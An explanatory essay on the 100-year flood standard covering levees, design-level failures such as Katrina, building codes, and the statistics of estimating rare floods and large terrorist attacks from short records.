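The danger of flooding falls gradually as the ground rises away from a river, but the rules change abruptly at the edge of the 100-year flood plain. Suppose one house stands just inside the line, with a 1.05% annual chance of flooding, and its neighbour just outside, with 0.95%. Over a 30-year mortgage, their chances of flooding are 27% and 25%. Yet only the first owner must build at or above the level of the 100-year flood and, with a federally backed mortgage, buy insurance. Pielke points out that the line matches no feature of the landscape and that regulators chose it arbitrarily.

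The 2004 forum concluded that in many parts of the country, new buildings cluster just outside the 100-year line, and that owners inside it often try to get their property taken off the map. The land just outside can also become more dangerous, because new roofs and roads upstream send more rain into the river. *Major Changes to ASCE 7-22 Flood Loads* (Coulbourne, Cox and Mandrick, 2024) calls the sudden drop in protection at the line a "waterfall" effect, and gives the example of two recently built houses outside the 100-year flood plain that Hurricane Michael severely damaged in 2018.

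A lot of property lies just beyond the 100-year line. *Assessing the Adequacy of the National Flood Insurance Program's 1 Percent Flood* (Galloway, Baecher and colleagues, 2006), a study for FEMA, cited estimates of 3.5 to 7 million buildings between the 100-year and 500-year lines. It found that about a third of flood damage came from floods larger than the 100-year flood. FEMA's *Updates to Floodplain Management and Protection of Wetlands Regulations* (2024) puts the replacement cost of federal buildings at $81 billion in the 100-year flood plain and $493 billion in the 500-year flood plain.

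The standard also leaves out how much worse a larger flood would be. In E&E News' *The myth of the 100-year flood*, Knight, an engineer at the University of Maryland, objects that it "doesn't reflect the risk, it reflects the probability." Suppose two towns build every house with its floor exactly at the level of the 100-year flood. In the first, on a broad plain, the 500-year flood is four inches higher and ruins the carpets. In the second, in a narrow valley, it is eight feet higher and reaches the ceilings. Both towns comply with the standard. Galloway and colleagues confirm that real flood plains differ this much, with inches between the two levels in some places and feet in others.

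Reports by the Army Corps of Engineers, which Galloway and colleagues cite, expect the 200-year flood on a river to do 1.5 times as much damage as the 100-year flood, and the 500-year flood 2.24 times as much. If the 100-year flood would cost a town $100 million, the larger two would cost $150 million and $224 million. The town has a 0.5% annual chance of a flood between the 100-year and 200-year levels, a 0.3% chance of one between the 200-year and 500-year levels, and a 0.2% chance of something larger still. Taking the middle of each of the first two ranges, and the bottom of the last, the expected annual loss from floods above the 1% level is at least

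0.5% × $125 million + 0.3% × $187 million + 0.2% × $224 million = $1.6 million

A town that treats everything beyond the line as safe leaves this sum out of its plans.

The line can also move after people have built. After two years of major floods on the Salt River in Phoenix, hydrologists decided that what they had called the 100-year flood was really a 50-year flood. Pielke asks what should happen to buildings affected by such a change. Their owners may have followed every rule and still face twice the annual risk of flooding they expected.

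### The levee effect

Gilbert White, who chaired the seminar that chose the 1% standard, had spent decades arguing that flood defences could make things worse. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers credits him with showing that levees and dams can increase damage when people develop land they believe the works protect. This growth of building and complacency behind a flood defence is the levee effect. Under American rules it goes roughly as follows:

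1. A town builds a levee that holds back floods up to the 100-year level. The smaller floods that used to remind people of the river stop reaching them.
2. FEMA takes the land behind the levee out of the regulated flood zone. National Academies' *Treatment of Levees Within the National Flood Insurance Program* traces this practice to 1973. Officials accepted many levees without inspecting them, because the federal government had built them or because they had already survived a large flood.
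3. Owners there no longer have to raise their floors or buy flood insurance, so building becomes cheaper and more people build.
4. Eventually a flood rises over the levee or breaks it. ASFPM's *National Flood Policy Challenges*, a position paper from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, warns that the water then often arrives faster and with more force than in a natural flood.
5. The flood covers streets of houses instead of fields, and many of the owners have no insurance.

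A 1982 National Research Council study concluded that the 1% standard was too low for levees protecting densely populated areas, and that certifying such levees violated the spirit of the flood insurance programme by encouraging people to build on flood plains. Galloway (2007) told a Senate committee much the same, adding that the standard gives less protection than Americans routinely expect against other hazards, especially fire. ASFPM (2007) argued that no town should build a levee to open up empty land for development, because of the kind of flooding that follows when a levee fails.

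### Do levees raise average damage?

A stronger claim is that flood defences increase total losses. *Availability* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on how people judge dangers by the examples they remember, repeats this claim from *The Environment as Hazard*, a 1978 book by Ian Burton, Robert Kates and White. In Yudkowsky's summary, dams make floods rarer, but each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. The economist Robin Hanson was surprised and asked in a comment how this could be so, and whether the largest floods became worse because people prepared less.

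The damage figures indicate how large the levee effect would have to be to raise a town's average flood damage. If floods above the 1% level cause a third of that damage, as they do nationally, a levee that stops all smaller floods removes the other two thirds. The average would then rise only if the larger floods did more than three times as much damage as before, which would happen if the amount of property behind the levee more than tripled. If water from a broken levee also did twice as much damage to each house as an ordinary flood, the property would have to grow by only a little over half. It would have to grow even less if people behind the levee stopped preparing, as Hanson suggests, because they would lose more in each house.

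So the claim could easily be true of a levee that turns farmland into a suburb, but it is probably false of one around an old town centre with no room to grow. Only growth that the levee caused should count, because most towns would have grown anyway. The more recent *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* (2022) makes a more cautious claim than Yudkowsky does, saying that levees can increase building on flood plains and that this may amplify losses if the levees fail. It does not estimate whether average damage rises.

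National loss totals can't show whether the 100-year line serves floods badly. The 2004 forum put American flood losses at about $6 billion a year, while a Congressional Budget Office report, which ASFPM cites, gives an average of $46 billion a year for the decade to 2024, in 2023 dollars. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference. But the country's wealth and population also grew, the two totals may not count the same losses, and much of the damage happened in places with no levee.

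Even if a levee raises average damage, it may be worth building. Jacopo Baima, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that people gain from using the land, and that the gain may well exceed the added damage. Suppose a flood over the levee has a 1% chance each year and would do $300,000 of damage to a house, for an expected loss of $3,000 a year. If living there is worth $5,000 a year more to a family than living on the next-best site, perhaps because it is close to work, the country is $2,000 a year better off with the house on the flood plain.

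Baima saw that this depends on who pays. If the family expects disaster relief to cover two thirds of its losses, it expects to pay only $1,000 of the $3,000 and will build even if the site is worth just $1,500 a year more to it. The country then loses $1,500 a year on the house. Compulsory insurance at an unsubsidised price would correct this, but American rules don't require insurance behind an approved levee, where people are most likely to misjudge the risk. The gain is therefore most plausible for ports and other businesses that need to be near the water, and least plausible for suburbs that could have been built on higher ground. The calculation also leaves out deaths.

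### A design level that outlived its evidence

In 1959 the Army Corps of Engineers and the Weather Bureau began developing the Standard Project Hurricane, the model storm that the defences of New Orleans would have to withstand. Its winds of 100 miles an hour would put it in Category 2 on the five-step scale forecasters later adopted, but some of its other features were closer to Category 4. The Corps generally described it as a fast-moving Category 3.

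The modellers wanted a representative storm, so they left out the most violent ones, including Hurricane Camille, which struck the Gulf Coast in 1969. Scott Alexander criticized the same mistake, leaving September 11 out of an average, but it is worse here because a design storm is meant to represent extremes. The Weather Bureau's successor later recommended a stronger model, but the Corps did not change its construction plans. Its cost-benefit calculations also omitted the cost of failure, which is far higher in a city than in the countryside. Under van Dantzig's rule, planners who estimate the loss from a flood at a tenth of its true size will accept floods ten times too often.

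Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans in August 2005. The outdated design storm was only part of the reason, since some of the floodwalls along the city's drainage canals gave way before the water reached their tops. A stronger design storm would have made the walls higher but not necessarily sounder. Critics can still fairly fault the Corps for continuing to use a 1959 figure after better evidence was available.

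### The Texas floods of July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded camps and houses in the Texas Hill Country. The flooding in central Texas killed 136 people, according to the National Housing Law Project. The dead included 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. FEMA had put the camp in the 100-year flood zone on its 2011 map, but between 2013 and 2020 it granted appeals that removed 30 of the camp's buildings from the zone. Such a decision frees the owner from the federal requirement to buy flood insurance without reducing the building's risk of flooding.

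FEMA's flood insurance maps show where the water would go in a 100-year flood and usually how high it would rise, but not how fast a river rises, whether a warning would reach people at night, or how many children sleep nearby. A stricter line might have kept some cabins off the low ground. People in the other cabins needed an alarm and a practised route uphill, which the federal building standard does not require.

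### Rarer floods in the building codes

American engineers have started to abandon the 100-year flood as the design standard for most buildings. In May 2023, a supplement to ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for the forces that buildings must withstand, extended its flood rules from the 100-year to the 500-year flood plain for all but the least important buildings. Coulbourne and colleagues explain that designing for the 100-year flood had not met the standard's own reliability targets. ASFPM's *ASCE 24-24 Delivers Major Update to Flood Resistant Design Standards* describes a companion standard on flood-resistant construction that uses the same flood levels to set how high buildings must stand.

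| Type of building | Design level | Chance of a flood that size or larger in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Some sheds and farm buildings | 100 years | 39% |
| Most houses, shops and factories | 500 years | 10% |
| Buildings whose failure would endanger many people or disrupt a community | 750 years | 6% |
| Buildings essential to emergency response and recovery | 1,000 years | 5% |

Many communities had already tried to improve on the 1% standard by adding freeboard, a fixed margin of a foot or two above the 100-year flood. Carol Friedland, who served on the committee for the companion standard, says its members found that a fixed margin gives different protection in different places. In the two imaginary towns, two feet of freeboard would keep floors on the plain well above the 500-year flood, but the same flood would put floors in the valley six feet under water. Setting the height by return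 period gives both towns the same chance of flooding, though the valley town must pay for much taller foundations.

In 2026 the International Code Council, whose model codes most American building departments use, agreed to include the 500-year level in its 2027 codes. NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) lists this among the changes home builders had opposed. NAHB expected the main building code to appear in September 2026 and the residential code in February 2027. The wider 500-year zone applies where FEMA's maps show the 500-year flood plain, according to ASFPM's *ASCE 24-24 to be Included in the 2027 Edition*. States and local governments must still adopt the codes and can amend them first, so for now most new houses need only meet the older rule.

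### The federal flood standard of 2015

The federal government's attempt to go beyond the 1% line has been less stable. In January 2015 President Obama ordered agencies to use a higher flood standard for building projects with federal money. They could base it on climate projections, add two feet to the 100-year flood level (three for critical buildings such as hospitals), or use the 500-year flood. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, President Biden restored it in 2021, and Trump revoked it again on his first day back in office in January 2025.

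Agencies had only recently written the standard into their rules. FEMA's rule took effect in September 2024, and six months later FEMA (2025) announced that it had stopped applying the standard and gone back to the 100-year flood for ordinary projects and the 500-year flood for critical ones. As of July 2026, FEMA had not proposed a formal repeal, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Rescinds Flood Rule that Saves Homes, Lives and Taxpayer Dollars* (2026).

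The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has gone further. In February 2025 it waived its requirement that new houses with federally insured mortgages stand two feet above the 100-year flood. HUD's *Temporary Partial Waiver of 24 CFR § 200.926d(c)(4)* (2026) extends the waiver for another year because of high house prices and a shortage of homes. Orrick's *HUD proposes rollback of 2024 floodplain standard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 HUD proposed to rescind most of its 2024 flood rule, and that HUD expects the repeal to save between $4.5 million and $85 million a year in construction costs. The repeal was still a proposal when public comments closed on 8 September, and Common Dreams' *Critics Decry Trump HUD's Proposed Rollback of Flood Protections for Low-Income Homes* (2026) covers the objections. The repeal is worthwhile only if the saving in construction costs exceeds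 the flood damage that the higher floors would have prevented.

### The case for keeping a single line

The 1% rule for federal projects lasted unchanged from 1977 to 2015. Its replacement lasted about two and a half years the first time and less than four the second. Defenders of the line can reasonably count this in its favour, because a rule that most people tolerate may prevent more damage over forty years than a better one that each new president cancels.

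A single line is also easy to apply. A clerk can compare a building plan with a map, a bank can tell whether a borrower needs insurance, and an owner can see that the neighbours face the same rule. The 2004 forum credited the standard with meeting the need for uniformity, easy administration and a baseline for fairness. White told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that he would have preferred each town to write its rules as part of a plan for using its flood plain. But many small towns have nobody to draw up such a plan or defend it in court.

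The forum considered six alternatives, some of them modest changes to the existing system. One of the more radical would require a cost-benefit analysis for every proposed building on a flood plain. Another would require flood insurance for every building in the country, priced by the building's height above the expected flood. Both would treat flood risk as gradual, which answers the main criticism of the line, but they would require far more data and decisions. The forum did not recommend any one of the six. Moving the line out to the 500-year flood would be simpler, although builders could then cluster just beyond the new line.

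There is also evidence that the rule works where it applies. Surveys after floods have found less damage to buildings built under the rules. Galloway and colleagues found that newer buildings inside the zone had made fewer than one insurance claim per 100 policies a year, about what a 1% standard should produce. However, their claims data give too favourable a picture because they end in 2004, the year before Katrina caused the worst flood in the programme's history up to then.

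Many of the critics' complaints are about how people use the line. The definition of a 100-year flood does not imply that land outside the flood plain is safe, or that people behind a levee do not need insurance. Officials could keep the line for building permits and still require insurance beyond it, which would remove much of the levee effect at little administrative cost.

### Planning for what exceeds the design level

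Security planners who use a design-basis threat face the same problem as a town behind a levee. Strengthening a building slightly does not help the people inside when an attack exceeds its design level, so planners need a separate plan for the residual risk.

A plan for warning and evacuation can save more lives than a higher levee. Suppose a flood over a levee would kill 50 people and has a 1% annual chance, so the expected toll is 0.5 deaths a year. Raising the levee to the 500-year level reduces this to 0.1. A warning system and practised evacuation that save 45 of the 50 reduce it to 0.05 on their own, and doing both reduces it to 0.01. The equivalents for an attack are all-hazards measures such as alarms, evacuation drills, hospital capacity, and off-site copies of important records.

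The levee effect has a counterpart in security. Suppose an agency strengthens its headquarters, then moves all its staff and equipment there because the building seems safe. A successful attack will then do far more harm than before, and the concentration may also make the building a more attractive target. A planner can limit these risks by capping how much the agency keeps in one place.

The flooding of New Orleans is a reason to review the design level on a fixed schedule, and to give the review to people who did not choose that level. Raising the level is expensive, so an agency that has already built to it has a motive to dismiss evidence that it is too low. An agency whose budget depends on the threat has a motive to dismiss evidence that the level is too high, so the reviewers should be as free to lower it as to raise it.

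## Can a short record show how often the rare event happens?

Reviewing a design level requires knowing how often the event happens, but most records are much shorter than the return period in question. Hydrologists have not solved this problem for rivers as fully as defenders of the flood comparison tend to assume, and their estimates are still rough. The worldwide record of terrorist attacks is good enough to make the problem less hopeless than the comparison's critics tend to assume, except for the very largest attacks.

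### Thirty years of yearly peaks

Suppose a gauge has recorded the highest flow of each year for 30 years. An analyst can rank the 30 peaks from largest to smallest and estimate the annual chance of each by dividing its rank by 31, one more than the number of years. The largest peak then has an annual chance of 1 ÷ 31, or about 3%. Ranking can't provide estimates for rarer floods, so the analyst has to fit a curve to the peaks and extend it to estimate the size of the 100-year flood, which has an annual chance of 1%.

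American federal agencies take their curve from Bulletin 17C, the *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* that John England and colleagues wrote for the USGS in 2018. The curve is the log-Pearson Type III distribution. The analyst takes the logarithm of each yearly peak and calculates the mean of the logarithms, their standard deviation (how widely they spread) and their skew (how lopsided the spread is). The flood with a given annual chance is then

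log *Q* = mean + *K* × standard deviation

where *Q* is the flow and *K* is a number from a table that depends on the annual chance and the skew.

If the logarithms have a mean of 4 (10,000 cubic feet per second), a standard deviation of 0.25 and no skew, *K* for the 1% flood is 2.33. Log *Q* is then 4.58, so the 100-year flood is about 38,200 cubic feet per second.

A different 30 years on the same river would have given a different answer. With no skew, the standard error of log *Q* is roughly

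(standard deviation ÷ √*n*) × √(1 + *K*²/2)

where *n* is the number of years. For 30 years it is 0.088. A 90% confidence interval, which should contain the true value for nine records out of ten, extends 1.645 standard errors either way. Here it runs from 27,400 to 53,200 cubic feet per second.

| Years of records | 90% interval for the 100-year flood (cubic feet per second) | Possible return period of a flow of 38,200 |
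|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21,400 to 67,900 | 11 to 2,300 years |
| 30 | 27,400 to 53,200 | 25 to 540 years |
| 60 | 30,200 to 48,300 | 36 to 320 years |
| 100 | 31,800 to 45,800 | 45 to 240 years |

With 30 years of records, the flow an analyst calls the 100-year flood might really be a 25-year flood or a 540-year flood. A longer record narrows this range slowly. Halving its width on a logarithmic scale takes four times as many years.

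These intervals are too narrow because they treat the skew as known. With only thirty peaks, the skew is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. A skew of 0.5 would raise the estimate from 38,200 to 46,900, and a skew of −0.5 would lower it to 30,800.

Builders can tolerate this better than the return periods suggest. On the Big Piney River, 50% more flow raised the water by little more than two feet, so a flow estimate that was a third too low would put a floor there about two feet too low.

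### Neighbouring rivers, flood marks and old mud

Few rivers have long records. In 2014 fewer than 500 American gauges had at least 90 years of yearly peaks, and only 11 had 120 years. Hydrologists therefore supplement these records with information from other sources.

Hydrologists first supplement a short record with data from other rivers in the same region. Under Bulletin 17C, analysts combine the skew at their own gauge with a regional value from many gauges, giving more weight to the more precise one. For a stream with no gauge, they use the flows of similar streams nearby. But 30 years of records from each of ten neighbouring rivers provide less information than 300 years of records from one river, because the same storms flood them all.

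Historical flood marks extend the record further back. A line on a church wall shows how high one flood came, and if the townspeople marked every flood above a certain height, the lack of other marks is evidence that no other flood reached that height. Marks and documents for the Danube at Passau, in Germany, go back to 1501. In *Lessons from a 500-year Record of Flood Elevations*, James Eychaner (2015) found that floods above the 50-year level came from 4 to 192 years apart. Passau had a 50-year flood in 2002 and a 500-year flood in 2013.

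Older evidence comes from the fine sediment that large floods leave in caves and on ledges above a river, which geologists can date. If the deposits beside the imaginary river show that no flood has passed 53,200 cubic feet per second in 1,000 years, that flow is very unlikely to be the 100-year flood, because the chance of going 1,000 years without a 100-year flood is about 1 in 23,000. The analyst can then discard the top of the 30-year interval, provided that the river behaved much the same a thousand years ago as it does now.

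All of this helps only if the records are right, and a single wrong number can matter because the largest events strongly affect the curve. A gauge at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, caught 11.10 inches of rain on 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, but the archive listed 1.10 inches. The National Weather Service's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) describes the error, which staff found while searching for extreme storms missing from the archives.

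### The dispute over stationarity

The fitted curve assumes stationarity, meaning that the chance of a flood of a given size doesn't change over time. In *Stationarity Is Dead*, the hydrologist Christopher Milly and colleagues (2008) argued that water planners should no longer assume this by default and should use probabilities that change over time. A warmer atmosphere holds more moisture and can drop more rain, and climate models projected that flow in many rivers would move outside its historical range.

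Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby responded in *Stationarity is undead* (2015) by re-examining three American rivers to which other researchers had fitted changing probabilities. They found that the more complex models were also more uncertain, so the new estimates might be no more credible than the old ones. Using a trend model also means assuming that the trend will continue for the whole life of the structure. Serinaldi and Kilsby did not deny that the climate was changing, but they advised using such a model only where an analyst can identify the mechanism behind the change. Otherwise they preferred a stationary curve with intervals wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

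The 30-year example shows how much uncertainty fitting a trend adds. Suppose the analyst also fits a straight-line trend to the logarithms, and the best line is flat. The estimate of the 100-year flood is still 38,200. But the true line might slope up or down, and the possible error grows as the analyst extends the line. For a year three decades after the last measurement, the 90% interval runs from about 14,800 to 98,600, which is too wide to use for sizing a bridge.

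The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Milly and colleagues wrote about the climate, using evidence from physics and models as well as gauges. Serinaldi and Kilsby examined what an analyst can learn by fitting a trend to one gauge's record. A planner can accept that the odds have changed and still be unable to measure the change from 30 yearly peaks.

Changing odds also make the labels hard to interpret. In *What does it mean to talk about a "1 in 600 year drought"?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman answered a reader who had seen that phrase applied to California, where good instrument records go back only about 100 years. Gelman thought that people who announce a hundred-year drought usually mean that the probabilities have changed and that such droughts now come every 20 years or so. He had no method for communicating this.

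### Houston's three "500-year" floods

Houston flooded over Memorial Day in 2015, in April 2016, and during Hurricane Harvey in August 2017. Reporters counted three "500-year" floods in three years. If the label was right, the chance of that at any one spot was 0.002 × 0.002 × 0.002, or 1 in 125 million.

Chance explains more of Houston's run of 500-year floods than it seems to. The floods of 2015 and 2016 were worst on different streams, and the county around Houston has 22 main watersheds. If they flooded independently, the chance of a 500-year flood in at least one of them would be about 4.3% a year, and the chance of one in each of three given years about 1 in 12,500. But people noticed Houston because of its run, so the calculation should include other cities where a run could have happened. Among 300 such cities watched for 40 years, about one run like Houston's should occur by luck,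 though the expected number is lower in reality because neighbouring watersheds flood together.

The estimates were also poor. In 2018 NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, revised its rainfall figures for Texas using decades of newer records, including Harvey's. The 100-year rainfall around Houston over 24 hours rose from 13 inches to as much as 18, and the old 100-year amount became roughly the 25-year amount. If the "500-year" floods had an annual chance of 1%, the same calculation for 22 watersheds gives a chance of about 1 in 130 that at least one watershed would have such a flood in each of the three years.

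The odds of flooding had also changed. *Attribution of extreme rainfall from Hurricane Harvey* (van Oldenborgh et al., 2017) estimated that global warming had made rainfall like Harvey's about three times as likely, with a range of 1.5 to 5. Roofs and roads also send water into the bayous faster than the prairie they replaced did.

The rainfall revision cannot show which of the last two explanations is right. NOAA assumed a constant climate when it calculated the new Texas figures, so any real increase in heavy rain over the decades appears in them as a correction to a bad estimate. The evidence that the odds changed comes from climate models and from records over a wide area, since three floods in one city could not have established it.

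### Rainfall estimates that change over time

NOAA is preparing a national rainfall atlas that drops the assumption of stationarity. Engineers currently size drains using Atlas 14, which assumes that the likelihood of extreme rainfall doesn't change over time. NOAA plans two volumes for its replacement, Atlas 15. The first will estimate present-day rainfall, allowing for trends in past measurements. The second will multiply those estimates by adjustment factors from climate models to project rainfall up to 2100. Using climate models partly meets Serinaldi and Kilsby's demand for a mechanism, but the projections will be only as good as the models' treatment of heavy rain.

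The government paused the Atlas 15 contracts for about a month in 2025, according to ASFPM's *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*. In ASCE's *Good news for engineers* (2025), Walker, an engineer at the University of Maryland, welcomed the project's return as a move away from "doing everything based on historical observations".

The replacement for Atlas 14 has fallen behind schedule. NOAA first planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states in 2025, then at the beginning of 2026. In May 2026 the National Weather Service expected to release them by September. The final version must wait for a 60-day public review, so even a September release would have left little time to publish it in 2026 as planned. Until it appears, Atlas 14 remains the national standard.

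### A curve for terrorist attacks

Statisticians have treated terrorist attacks in much the same way as river peaks. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) used a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006, including 9,101 that killed at least one person. It found that among attacks that killed at least 12 people, death tolls followed a power law, in which the chance of an attack falls by a constant factor, here about 24, each time the death toll is multiplied by ten.

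Clauset and colleagues used people's heights to illustrate how slowly a power law declines. If heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average as now, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The pattern held for different weapons, and severe attacks came at a fairly steady rate, averaging one every 6.9 days from 1977 to 1997 and one every 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006. The researchers concluded that very large attacks belonged to the same pattern as small ones. But they warned against treating terrorism like a natural disaster, because a policy that dealt with its causes could change the pattern.

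In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used the record of terrorist attacks to estimate how likely an attack as large as the one on New York on September 11, which killed 2,749 people, had been. They started with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack so that it would not raise the estimate of its own probability. The largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people.

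Here is a simplified version of their calculation. They found 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. If the death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, the chance that a given attack kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749 ÷ 10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the 994 attacks is that large is about 32%.

In the full version, they drew 10,000 new sets of attacks at random from the real ones and refitted the curve to each set to see how much the estimate varied. They also tried two other curves that fitted the data about as well as the power law but fall faster for the largest attacks. The last column below gives their intervals as return periods, as if the rate had been constant.

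| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 deaths upwards | 30% | 20% to 41% | 77 to 180 years |
| Power law, starting point refitted each time | 35% | 18% to 67% | 36 to 200 years |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% | 130 to 330 years |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% | 210 to 610 years |

A second database, which defined terrorism more broadly, gave an estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Clauset and Woodard concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. Their main result, a range of 11% to 35%, covers only the best estimates from the four fits, so it understates their uncertainty.

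### Beyond the largest attack on record

The journal printed replies to the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted the curve that hydrologists and engineers commonly use for extremes above a threshold. That curve is more flexible than a power law and can bend downwards for the largest events.

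Reich and Porter's estimate depended on which attacks they included. When they used all 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths, the chance of one as large as September 11 was about 9% over the four decades. It fell to 1% when they used only the 102 attacks with more than 50 deaths, and to almost zero when they used only the 33 with more than 100. They compared the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most wet days but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. Thunderstorms are a weak basis for predicting tropical storms, and Reich and Porter doubted that all 853 attacks were comparable to September 11.

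Mohler (2013) pointed out that among 994 attacks drawn from the power law, there is a 5% chance that the largest kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills more than 37,000. Some of the attacks used to fit the curve involved knives or guns, which he doubted could ever kill 10,000 people in one attack. When he refitted the attacks with explosives, using a second, steeper line for the largest ones, the estimated chance that explosives would produce an attack as large as September 11 fell from 37% to about 4%.

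Clauset and Woodard's intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The 90% intervals contained that answer about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that raising the threshold throws away data, and that a flexible curve fitted to a few dozen attacks may fit chance features of the sample. They preferred the power law partly because researchers had proposed reasons why attacks would follow one. They accepted that statistics offered no clear way to choose between curves that fit the data equally well but differ for the largest events.

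The central weakness of any estimate beyond the largest event on record is that it depends on facts outside the data. The data can show that a curve fits attacks with up to 500 deaths, but whether the curve continues to 2,749 deaths depends on factors such as which weapons attackers can obtain and how many people gather in one place. A new weapon could make the curve's estimate too low, and a physical limit could make it too high. Flood curves can fail in the same way when snowmelt causes most of the yearly peaks and a rare hurricane causes the worst one.

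### The forecast and October 7

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as September 11 in 2012–2021. The result depended heavily on the number of deadly attacks a year, which had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan. They estimated the chance at 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000.

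No such attack happened in those ten years. This counts against the most pessimistic forecast, which gave a quiet decade only a 6% chance, but is only weak evidence for or against the others. Someone who assumed 2,000 attacks a year and initially thought the power law and the log-normal curve equally likely should now favour the log-normal by only 60 to 40. The database used for the forecast stopped in 2009, so nobody can say exactly which scenario came about.

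On October 7, 2023, Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The attack was less than half the size of the attacks being forecast and came after the forecast period had ended, but it is still a useful test of the curves. Under a power law with an exponent of 2.4, about 1 in 25 attacks that kill more than 100 people should kill more than 1,000. Reich and Porter's best fit to attacks above 100 deaths puts that share at about 1 in 50,000. Vision of Humanity's *Deadliest terror groups in 2024* counts four attacks with more than 1,000 deaths since 1970. That record fits the power law much better, although Reich and Porter's fit was uncertain enough to allow a heavier tail.

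The result depends on what counts as one attack. Hydrologists argue about gauge errors, but not about whether high water was one flood or several. Clauset and colleagues' database has a separate entry for each target, city and day, so it counts September 11 as three attacks. *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, from CSIS, describes more than 1,000 fighters crossing the border at nearly 30 points. Under the database's rule, October 7 would become many attacks, none with more than 1,000 deaths. The largest would be the one at a music festival, where more than 360 people died. CSIS ranks October 7 as the third-deadliest attack since 1970, while Vision of Humanity ranks it as the deadliest since September 11. CSIS excludes massacres that were part of a campaign of ethnic cleansing, as well as attacks on military targets.

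Israel's own history would have been a poor guide. According to CSIS, the worst previous attack there, in 1978, killed 38 people. An analyst with 75 years of Israeli records would have had to imagine an attack about 31 times as deadly as any in them. Worldwide data gave a better indication of the risk. Under the worldwide power law, roughly 1 in 125 attacks that kill at least 38 people kill at least 1,200.

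A short record can also mislead by containing too many disasters. White (2013) gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864, when no president had been assassinated, would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but only one more president was assassinated.

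Some statisticians now let the rate of rare events vary over time. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) applies one model to hourly wind gusts at High Bradfield in England and to daily deaths from terrorism worldwide. In a Hawkes process, each event raises the chance of another for a while, which suits both storms and insurgencies. Such a model can follow a wave of attacks once it has begun, but it is less useful for predicting the next decade, because attackers may respond to new defences or find a new cause.

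### When a heavy tail defeats the average

The exponent of a power law determines how far an analyst can trust an average. If the exponent is above 3, the sample average approaches the true average about as quickly as it does for ordinary data, and halving the error takes roughly four times as many events. Between 2 and 3, a true average exists, but the sample average approaches it more slowly. At 2.4, halving the error takes about 11 times as many events. At 2 or below, there is no true average, and the sample average keeps drifting upwards as larger events arrive, until it reaches the limit set by the size of the population.

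For terrorism as a whole, the historical average is a usable guide. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks with more than 1,000 deaths are about 1 in 630 of those with at least 10, and they cause about 16% of the deaths in that group. A record with none of them would therefore understate the group's average by about a sixth. Attacks with 10 to 100 deaths cause 60%, in line with the curve that one of Scott Alexander's readers fitted. But for international attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of about 1.9, and on that curve the historical average is useless for predicting future deaths.

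The record is even less reliable for wars. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) includes a study of armed conflicts, mostly those with more than 50,000 deaths. The study estimates that the true average death toll is at least three times the recorded average.

A single event can also distort a year's total. Deaths from terrorism rose by 22% in 2023, to 8,352, according to Vision of Humanity's *Key findings from the 2024 Global Terrorism Index*. Without the October 7 attack, they would have risen by 5%.

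### Leaving out rare events

In *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 1*, David Etkin, Aaida Mamuji and Lee Clarke (2018) concluded that planners who leave out rare events can seriously underestimate the total risk, though including them is hard because there is so little data.

*Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2* (Mamuji and Etkin, 2019) surveyed the emergency plans of all 50 American states and 13 Canadian provinces and territories, along with nine national risk registers. Many of these use a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood and harm. A 1995 American standard put everything with an annual chance below 1% into a single "unlikely" class, so a 150-year flood and a 10,000-year flood counted as equally likely, although the first is nearly 70 times as frequent. Mamuji and Etkin also object to treating two dangers as equal just because their expected annual losses match. A town can carry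 on indefinitely while losing 1% of its property every year, but it may never recover from a once-a-century disaster that destroys everything.

The first finding is true almost by definition, since leaving out any loss makes the total smaller. The size of the difference depends on the hazard. Floods above the 1% level cause about a third of American flood damage, so a planner who ignores them misses that share of the risk.

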